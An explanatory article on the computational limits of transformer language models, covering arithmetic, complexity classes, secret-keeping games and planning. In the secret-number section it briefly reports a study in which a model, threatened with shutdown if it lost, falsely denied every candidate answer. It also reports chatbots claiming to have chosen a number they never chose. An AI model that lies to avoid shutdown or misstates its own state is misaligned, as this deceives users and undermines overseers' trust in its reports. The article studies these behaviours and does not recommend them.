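The researchers then examined the successful network's internal workings. In its first layer, each attention head, a component that picks out particular tokens to read, attended to one digit from each factor. The network stored information about the two digits' product at that position in the text. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, its second layer retrieved the stored products for that column. Using a simple statistical tool, the researchers could also read the column's running total (the sum with its incoming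 carry) from the network's internal state. These readings were much less accurate in the network that failed.

The failed network's errors on the first digit and the last two soon fell to almost nothing. It later learned the third digit from the right, but never the four between that digit and the first. When the researchers added a second training objective, which rewarded the network for predicting the running total, it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing any written working.

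Enlarging the network to 12 layers did not have the same effect. With ordinary training, it still scored under 1%. But Bai and colleagues also cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% after fine-tuning, so a 12-layer network is too small to show what increasing the size can achieve.

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how these systems work, shows the same pattern in a general model. The model multiplied three pairs of small numbers, with and without a worked method in the prompt. Without the method, it gave 26,911 for 299 × 89 (correct answer 26,611) and 24,072 for 378 × 64 (correct answer 24,192). Both wrong answers have the right digits at each end and errors in the middle. With the method, all three products were right. Three examples only illustrate the pattern, and the model may have written some working in both conditions.

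More recent work found that very small models struggle with the addition. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained networks with about 10.6 million parameters. The networks reliably learned the partial products and how many zeros to put after each, but failed when they had to add as many as nine terms at once without writing down intermediate sums.

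Researchers disagree about how to describe this difficulty, but their accounts are compatible. Bai and colleagues say that multiplication has long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the question, and that ordinary training fails to find them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that long multiplication, as children learn it, never involves more than two digits and a carry at a time, and that the long-range dependency comes from how the problem is laid out. Multiplication is easy when the model can write out these small steps one by one, but hard when it must answer at once, because it then has to combine the distant digits itself.

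### What one pass can compute

Bai and colleagues showed what one small network can learn. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, sets a limit on what any network of this type could do in a single pass, regardless of its training.

The limit is TC⁰, which *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines as the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, some of which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value. Constant depth means the number of layers of gates stays the same as the input gets longer. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

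William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate a transformer if it has a fixed number of layers and computes with logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. As *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains, the proof works because an attention layer computes weighted averages over all positions in the text, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth. Anything such a transformer computes in one pass is therefore in TC⁰.

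The theorem doesn't depend on the training objective, so a transformer trained to classify sentences or fill in blanks would have the same limit. Altabaa and colleagues describe the TC⁰ results as covering transformers in which every position can draw on the text both before and after it, whereas a next-token predictor uses only the text before. If a task needs more than TC⁰, failure in one pass is evidence about the network's depth, not about whether it is a token predictor.

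It is a standard result that multiplication does not need more than TC⁰, and the table above suggests why. None of the 16 partial products depends on another, so a circuit can compute them all at the same time. It then has to add them, and threshold gates can add a long list of numbers in constant depth. When two numbers are added, a carry reaches a given column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once, rather than column by column as a person does. The TC⁰ limit therefore does not explain why a model fails at multiplication.

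A transformer cannot necessarily learn every problem in TC⁰, because the theorem only gives an upper bound. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions that a problem would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, a problem called parity, is in TC⁰, but the small transformers they trained on it could not fit even their training examples. They conclude that the obstacle was in the training process, and warn that a theory may correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason.

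### Chains of permutations

Theorists believe that some fairly simple problems lie outside TC⁰. In one example, five people are in five rooms, and the task is to work out where everyone ends up after a long list of instructions such as "Ann and Ben swap rooms". The natural method is to go through the list in order, because each swap acts on the result of the earlier ones. Each instruction is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the five people, so the task is to compose a long chain of permutations.

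Instructions can be combined faster than one at a time. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) describes the method as a balanced tree. Each round combines the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which halves the length of the list. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list would still need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers could perform.

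This puts the problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five items is complete for NC¹, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. If constant-depth threshold circuits could compose lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. The number five matters because these circuits can compose lists of any length when the permutations are of four or fewer items.

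By late November 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, although most theorists think they are. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called it a central open problem to show that any explicit function needs more than polynomial size in TC⁰. AI systems have since settled many old questions in theoretical computer science, but the 40 groups of results listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) do not include a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply to build polynomials. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

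Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested language models on this problem. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, gave the right answer for 3 of 100 chains of only two permutations. It usually gave the latest permutation as the result. When it could write intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right.

The theorem does not explain this striking gap. Five items have 120 arrangements, so there are only 14,400 pairs, and a constant-depth circuit could look up the answer in a table. The theorem is about chains that grow without limit, so no result at a fixed length can confirm it. Lee, who chose the task because of the theorem, makes the same point about errors on finite inputs. As with four-digit multiplication, it is more likely that the model never learned a way to do the task in one pass.

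### What written steps add

Written working changes what the theory predicts because it adds forward passes. In the room-swap example, the model can write down who is where after each instruction, so the next pass only has to apply one more swap, however long the list is.

How much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
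|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A number that grows like log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| A number that grows like n | Every regular language, including chains of permutations of five items |
| A number that grows like a power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves the second row by counting the texts a model could write. If each step is a choice between two symbols, ten steps allow only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different texts. In general, c × log₂ n steps allow nᶜ texts, which is polynomial in n. A circuit can have a separate part for each text, check them all at the same time, and accept if one is valid. This adds only two layers of gates. A few words of working therefore don't take a model beyond TC⁰, although they may still help it in practice.

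The third row is another result from Merrill and Sabharwal, which Lee summarises. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the input once. The rooms fit this description because there are only 120 ways to arrange five people.

The last row follows because, as Altabaa and colleagues note, a transformer can simulate any computation if it can write enough intermediate tokens. A polynomial number of steps can't take it beyond polynomial time, since each forward pass is itself a polynomial-time computation. The last two rows go beyond the first only if some of these problems lie outside TC⁰, which is believed but not proved.

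Lee's measurements fit the idea that the amount of working has to grow with the problem. Qwen3.8-27B solved every test chain of 8, 16 and 32 permutations, writing about 230 to 250 tokens per permutation. On lists of room swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each answered all five of the longest lists correctly.

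Four of the ten models that Lee tested solved none of the 1,000-swap lists, even with written reasoning. In another condition, the models only had to extract the swaps from the text, and a small program combined them. Lee tested seven models this way at every length, including those four, and all seven solved every list. They could read each instruction and had trouble only keeping track of the result. The theory guarantees that enough steps exist, but not that a model will carry them out without errors.

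### Repeating the layers

If depth is the limit, more depth should help even when the objective stays the same. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues present a model that makes it possible to test this. It still outputs a next-token distribution, but it can run some of its layers repeatedly first.

The model has three parts. Two opening layers turn the text x into an internal representation e. A core of four layers, R, then updates an internal state s, which starts out random. Two closing layers, C, convert the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

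sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

The number of repeats, r, can be different each time the model runs. The text passes through 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers with one repeat and 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers with 32 repeats, but the number of parameters stays the same. During training, the researchers picked r at random and minimised the usual error in predicting the next token.

They also trained a second model on the same data, with the same number of parameters but no repeats. The table compares the models on school science questions (ARC-Easy), recall of scientific facts (SciQ) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). GSM8K was scored in two ways, and the table gives the lower score.

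| Model | Training tokens | ARC-Easy | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without repeats | 180 billion | 46.4% | 73.2% | 1.8% |
| Repeating model, 32 repeats | 180 billion | 53.6% | 80.6% | 9.0% |
| Repeating model, 1 repeat | 800 billion | 34.9% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Repeating model, 32 repeats | 800 billion | 69.9% | 93.5% | 34.8% |

The last two rows show the same network with the same weights. It solves none of the word problems with one repeat and about a third of them with 32, so next-token prediction does not explain the failure with one repeat. The comparison exaggerates the effect of depth, because training mostly used more than one repeat and stopping after the first cuts the model's usual computation short.

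Comparison with the twin is fairer and shows a smaller but still large gain on the word problems. But it can't fully isolate the effect of depth, because each repeat also adds computation. The 3.5-billion-parameter model used about as much computation in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The GSM8K test also allowed written reasoning, so the extra layers supplemented that reasoning rather than replacing it.

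Repeating layers can remove the theoretical limit only if the number of repeats grows with the input. If the number stays at 32 however long the input is, the depth is still constant, and the model can still solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. To follow the balanced tree for a chain of permutations, the model would need about one more repeat each time the chain doubled in length.

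## Keeping a number secret

Written steps help a model because later forward passes can read them. When a user asks a model to think of a number and keep it secret, the model loses this help because it is not allowed to write down the number it will need later. People find the task trivial, but many chat systems cannot do it.

### What carries over between tokens

Suppose a user asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10, and the model replies "Ready". When the user then asks "Is it 7?", the model runs again on the request, the word "Ready" and the new question. Its weights have not changed, and the user can see everything new in its input.

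In practice, the software saves intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why a secret number could not survive there. The weights and the tokens so far fully determine the saved values, so the system could delete them and compute the same ones again. The software chooses randomly only when it picks a token, so if the model wrote no number, no random draw selected one.

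A model that hasn't written down its secret number has chosen one only if the text so far already determines it. For example, a network might arrive at the same number whenever it receives the same conversation, much as a person might always pick their birthday. Otherwise, the model has only a probability distribution over possible numbers. If the user asked for the number now, the model might give "7" a probability of 60% and "6" a probability of 20%. Even if it answered 7, it wouldn't have picked 7 beforehand, because the same request could also have produced 6.

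### Continuing the same conversation twice

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot that is meant to be thinking of an object makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, instead of picking an object and sticking to it. Every object that fits the answers so far is still possible, which they call a superposition, and each new answer rules some objects out. They do not claim that the network contains a list of these objects.

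One proposed test uses the chatbot's regenerate button. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. When the player regenerates the response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which should not happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

The LessWrong post *There is no one there* (2026) describes a similar test with numbers that Gunnar Zarncke devised. The temperature was zero, so the software always took the most probable token. A Mistral model wrote that it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. The author then continued the same conversation in two ways, each starting with a different question. The model answered that its number was greater than 50 in one version and 50 or less in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results. Commercial systems can vary slightly even at temperature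 zero, but the author checked that Mistral's answers were repeatable.

The post treats this as evidence that language models are not conscious. One commenter objected that the cause is missing memory. Someone who woke up with no memory of yesterday, and read in a transcript that they had picked a number, could not say which number it was either. Zarncke no longer thinks the test reveals much about consciousness. The test does show that the model's claim to have chosen a number was false.

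### Adding up the yes answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into a numerical check in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They ask the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then insert a scripted reply, written as the model's, confirming that it has. In separate copies of this conversation, they ask whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. They ask each question 200 times and add up the ten rates of "yes".

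If a player has picked a number and answers honestly, the total must be one. Let P(i) be the probability that the player picked i. The player says yes to "Is it i?" only if the number is i, so

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to n) = P(1) + … + P(n) = 1.

The player may favour some numbers over others, as long as the choice does not depend on which question comes next. Here is an invented example with three numbers.

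| Player | Yes to 1 | Yes to 2 | Yes to 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a number first, usually 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Has no number, and says no because each guess is probably wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no number, and says yes half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Has no number, and says yes a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

If the total is far from one, the player either has no number or is not answering honestly. But a total of one does not prove that the player has a number, as the last row shows.

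Of the 17 models, 12 had totals of about 0.2 or less, and seven of those never said yes. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to one, and said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence. Models that sometimes said yes tended to favour 7, which people also often choose.

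A low total does not necessarily mean that the model has no number. The check assumes honest answers, but a model might say no because the user told it not to reveal the number. The scripted reply also makes the test unfair to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.64, because it prevents them from writing down a number in private before replying. The script makes no difference for a model without private reasoning, since the cache would be the same if the model had written those words itself.

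In another of the team's tests, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. In a control experiment, that rose to 21% when the team told it the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings. Being told the object evidently helped, but GPT-4o still contradicted itself in most games, which suggests another cause besides the missing memory that Huang and colleagues mainly blame.

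Another test used a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the list, and follows instructions to move and remove numbers until one is left. If the model makes no mistakes, this number always matches one it set aside earlier. Most models without written reasoning got a match in under 7% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1 got one in all 150. Since the earlier replies were again scripted, R1 could not have remembered four numbers from the start. It could succeed by inventing them at the end and working through the trick in its reasoning.

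### A consistent player with no number

Kocakir and Ugurdag tested a current product, ChatGPT Voice, as the host of Bulls and Cows. In this game, the host picks a number with five different digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. The researchers played five games in Turkish on 26 November 2026. Software chose each guess from the numbers that fitted all of ChatGPT's previous answers.

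In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have a number and then contradicted itself somewhere between its fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were right. After the researchers gave up, it named a number in four of the games, and each number contradicted most of its answers in that game. In the other game, it said it had forgotten the number. Five games on one account are a small sample, but the contradictions are unambiguous.

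A host with no number can still answer consistently. It could respond to each guess by choosing at random from the numbers that fit its earlier answers, answering as if that were the secret, and then discarding it. In a game with the numbers 1 to 3, if the player asks "Is it 2?", the host says no with probability 2/3. That leaves 1 and 3, which are equally likely, so the game ends on 3 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A host who had picked a number at random beforehand would produce the same probabilities.

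Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a host for Bulls and Cows, which has 27,216 possible numbers. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's, and a player could not have told the two apart. But the host has to check every answer against the whole history to stay consistent. A simulated host that checked on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that never checked contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. Contradictions within a game therefore reflect poor reasoning about earlier answers as well as a missing number. Continuing the same conversation in several ways is a better test of whether the host has chosen a number, because a host without one would give conflicting answers across the copies even if it never contradicted itself within a game.

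### Somewhere to keep the number

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the limit is "easily overcome". The chatbot could record the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or write it in encoded form in the visible conversation. Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested Base64, an encoding that most people can't read without decoding it.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested the hidden monologue with reasoning models. Each model hosted Hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, the researchers made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In the others, they asked whether each of five candidates, including the revealed word, was the secret word. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. The table gives pass rates over 50 games.

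| Model | Reasoning discarded each turn | All reasoning kept | Short private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Every row uses the same network, so the large differences come from what the surrounding software saves. Four existing memory systems did not help because they mostly stored what the user had said. Their pass rates ranged from 0% to 14%. Private notes helped less when the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of those tests and often gave the illness away.

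Discarded reasoning also causes failures in commercial products. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host Hangman, and its reasoning summary showed that it had picked "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no.

AI companies have since made it easier to keep a model's reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini disappears after each turn, but newer code in OpenAI's *Conversation state* requests it in encrypted form for later turns. Anthropic now keeps earlier reasoning by default for many Claude models, including Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. These settings are for software developers, and Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether consumer voice products also keep earlier reasoning.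 Keeping the reasoning preserves the number only if the model wrote it there.

Even a stored choice does not guarantee honest answers. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had models play twenty questions and name their chosen object in a separate field of every reply. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. Under ordinary rules, no model denied every candidate. When the prompt included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every candidate in 42% of games, even though its earlier replies contained its choice.

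### Choices that stay unwritten

Another reply is that a model can settle on a number without writing it. An early layer could compute the number while the network processes "Ready", and the network could retrieve it through attention when processing later tokens. The design allows this, and models sometimes prepare a word before they write it. But the network's depth is fixed, so if the number emerges in a late layer, few layers remain for answering questions about it.

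Some evidence suggests that models can hold information they haven't written. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) reports that when models are told to think about a concept while writing something else, they represent that concept internally, even at 270 million parameters. But in that experiment, the prompt supplies the concept. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data. That secret is in the weights, so it is the same in every conversation.

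A fixed choice of this kind would also fall outside an impossibility proof by Baldelli and colleagues. The proof takes two secret words that both fit the conversation so far and a question to which they require different answers. A model that has only the conversation gives the same distribution of answers whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be right for both. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret given the same text. A model that always picked "planet" would not meet that assumption and would be consistent, although regular players would soon learn the word.

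GPT-OSS 120B comes close to having such a habit, since it clearly favoured "planet" when the researchers asked it to reveal its word. But this preference did not make it stick to one word. Without private memory, it passed only 12% of the Hangman tests and often said yes to several words.

### What the token-predictor description predicts

If a model only turns the text so far into a next-token distribution, it is likely to reply "I've thought of a number" when asked to think of one, whether or not a number exists, and copies of the same conversation can lead to incompatible answers. Shanahan and colleagues reasoned this way in 2023, and later experiments confirmed it.

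The prediction depends on what the model receives as input, not on its training objective. A network trained only to win at twenty questions would also be unable to keep a random choice if it had nowhere to record it. The models that passed the Hangman test with private notes were still predicting the next token, but their input included the secret word.

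## Finding a path and choosing a rhyme

A chatbot asked to think of a secret number usually hasn't chosen one if it hasn't written it down. A model that produces one token at a time without writing out a plan may likewise have no plan, and may be picking each token only to fit the previous ones. Some critics conclude that such a model cannot plan at all, often arguing that its errors build up.

### Errors that compound

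Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models are doomed because they are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the ones before it. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he set out the argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text away from every correct answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

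P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 200, the chance of no errors is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but thinks it cannot eliminate the problem. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he has since presented the same case to an academic audience.

| Error rate per token | Chance of an error in 200 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In 10,000 tokens |
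|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

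If a model can recover from errors, its reasoning can stay mostly on track however long the text becomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sound reasoning goes wrong at 1% of steps and faulty reasoning gets back on track at 10% of steps. In the long run, the reasoning is off track 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of the time. A model can recover by writing a correction, but this doesn't help when every token of the output has to be right, as in a long puzzle solution with no room for corrections.

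Error rates also vary from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, and gives them their own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. If 10 of 200 tokens have an error rate of 0.01 and the rest have a rate of 0.0001, the chance of at least one error is 11%, compared with 87% if all 200 had a rate of 0.01. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, the exponential decline returns. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which exponential decline is unavoidable when every token depends on all the earlier ones, but avoidable when each depends only on its neighbours.

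Recent models evidently make uncorrectable errors on far fewer than 1% of tokens. In Lee's room-swap test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five of the longest lists, typically using about 27,700 reasoning tokens for each. If it could never recover from an error, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in 200,000 tokens to have even a 50% chance of solving all five.

### Training on correct answers

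Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that compounding errors are not the most serious problem. A model that predicts the next token correctly 99% of the time, given correct text so far, has learned the task well. Software that checked its steps and went back after each error might still get a correct answer from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training always produces a model that good.

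By the product rule for probabilities, every process that produces text has a matching next-token distribution, even one in which an author plans everything in advance. This is a common defence of token prediction, but it doesn't answer the question here, because the rule doesn't guarantee that training will find that distribution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish two things that people call next-token prediction. When a model generates text, each new token depends on the tokens it has already produced, including any mistakes. During training, the model is instead given the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. If the correct answer is A, B, C, the model learns to predict C after A and B, even if it would not have produced B itself.

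Compounding errors arise during generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that teacher forcing can cause a different failure, in which the model never learns to predict the right token.

### The star graph

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which separate arms lead out from a central node. Suppose one arm runs 7, 3, 9, 4 and another runs 7, 5, 1, 8. The model receives the connections in random order (1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 3–9, 5–1), along with the start, 7, and the goal, 8. It must write the path 7, 5, 1, 8.

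This is easier to solve backwards. Only one connection leads to 8, and it comes from 1. Only one leads to 1, and it comes from 5. But the model has to write the path forwards and the task allows no written working, so it must work all of this out in one forward pass before it writes the 5.

| Correct path so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 |
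| 7, 5 | 1 | Look up the connection that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Look up the connection that starts at 1 |

Teacher forcing supplies the left-hand column during training, so the network can predict every node after the first choice with a simple lookup, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer. Once the network has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace a path backwards.

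Only the first choice still requires the full method, which is very hard to learn from one token. The network has to combine several lookups, and a mistake in any of them usually gives the wrong node, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, the network would have to find one combination out of 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the network has had helpful prior training or can do many steps in parallel.

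They trained a small transformer, the older pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba network on 200,000 graphs of each type. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different labels. All three did about as well as guessing, scoring around 50% with two arms, 20% with five and 10% with ten. Changing the training made a large difference, as the results for GPT-2 Large show. The path lengths include the central node.

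| Graph | Ordinary training | Correct path hidden during training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The networks scored low because they had not learned to choose the correct arm, not because errors compounded along the path. When the researchers gave the small transformer the correct first node, it nearly always completed the path, even when the path was 40 nodes long. When they supplied a randomly chosen first node instead, all three networks followed that arm to its end more than 95% of the time, except on graphs with 20 arms.

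Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing the correct path in the input with dummy tokens, so the network has to predict every node on the path from the graph and the goal. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. But the method failed on the larger graphs, and networks trained from scratch mostly could not learn this way.

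Writing the path backwards worked much better, although the two smaller networks still failed with 20 arms. The model outputs 8, 1, 5, 7, so each step is a single lookup and requires no planning. This model still learns by teacher forcing and predicts one token at a time. The ordinary training failed because of its objective combined with the order of the answer. A model that could write out its working before answering could trace the path backwards first and then copy it out forwards.

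### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to other tasks, including writing stories. In one of their examples, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The author must plan the twist before writing the betrayal. But during training, a model is given the betrayal before it predicts the explanation, so it might learn to explain odd events without learning to set them up. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They also tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large.

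Frydenlund (2025) disputes their broader conclusion in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Frydenlund confirmed the original failure on a graph of only nine nodes, even with 100 million training examples, but found that small changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change was to hide or replace some of the correct nodes in the input, so that the network must learn to look up several connections in a row. Another was to list each arm's connections in order, though still mixed with those of other arms.

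Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they let the network learn the task in parts, and that the network can succeed even if it also learns the shortcut. Frydenlund therefore considers the claim that next-token training is insufficient for planning "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". But success became less common as the graphs grew, so these changes are better as evidence that next-token training can sometimes teach planning than as a practical way to do it.

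Other researchers have changed the training objective instead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks trained to predict several nodes ahead did better on a two-arm star graph than networks trained to predict only the next node, once they had enough data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had the network predict its own next internal state, which succeeded on every star graph tested, including some on which multi-token methods failed. Both kinds of model can still generate text one token at a time, so how a model generates text does not determine whether it can learn this task.

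### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024 that had not been specially trained to plan. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

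A model could write that second line in two ways. It could improvise until it neared the end and then look for a word that rhymed and made sense. Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that led there. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes the model's calculations hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates part of the network using 30 million features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or rhyme sound. They traced which features strengthened others and which raised the probability of the word "rabbit". Because the replacement only approximates the original model, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the strength of features in the original.

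The trace led back to the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. At that token, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit". They could also make the model end the line with "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it", by inserting a feature for that word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

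The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features strengthened others associated with comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model use a different construction. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

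These interventions are much stronger evidence of planning than a rhyme alone, because improvisation can also produce rhymes. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features failed to capture some of the planned words. They also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample of successes. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights.

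### Measuring plans in open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests and ran them on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into two parts. Forward planning means the model represents a later word, or some property of it, before reaching it. Backward planning means the model uses this representation to choose the words in between. They call planning implicit when it happens only inside the network.

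To test forward planning, researchers had each model process many lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and many ending in another, such as "-ight". They averaged the model's internal states at the end of the line for each group and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the state for a new line, at only one token and one layer, which should push the model from the first rhyme towards the second. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did.

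For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

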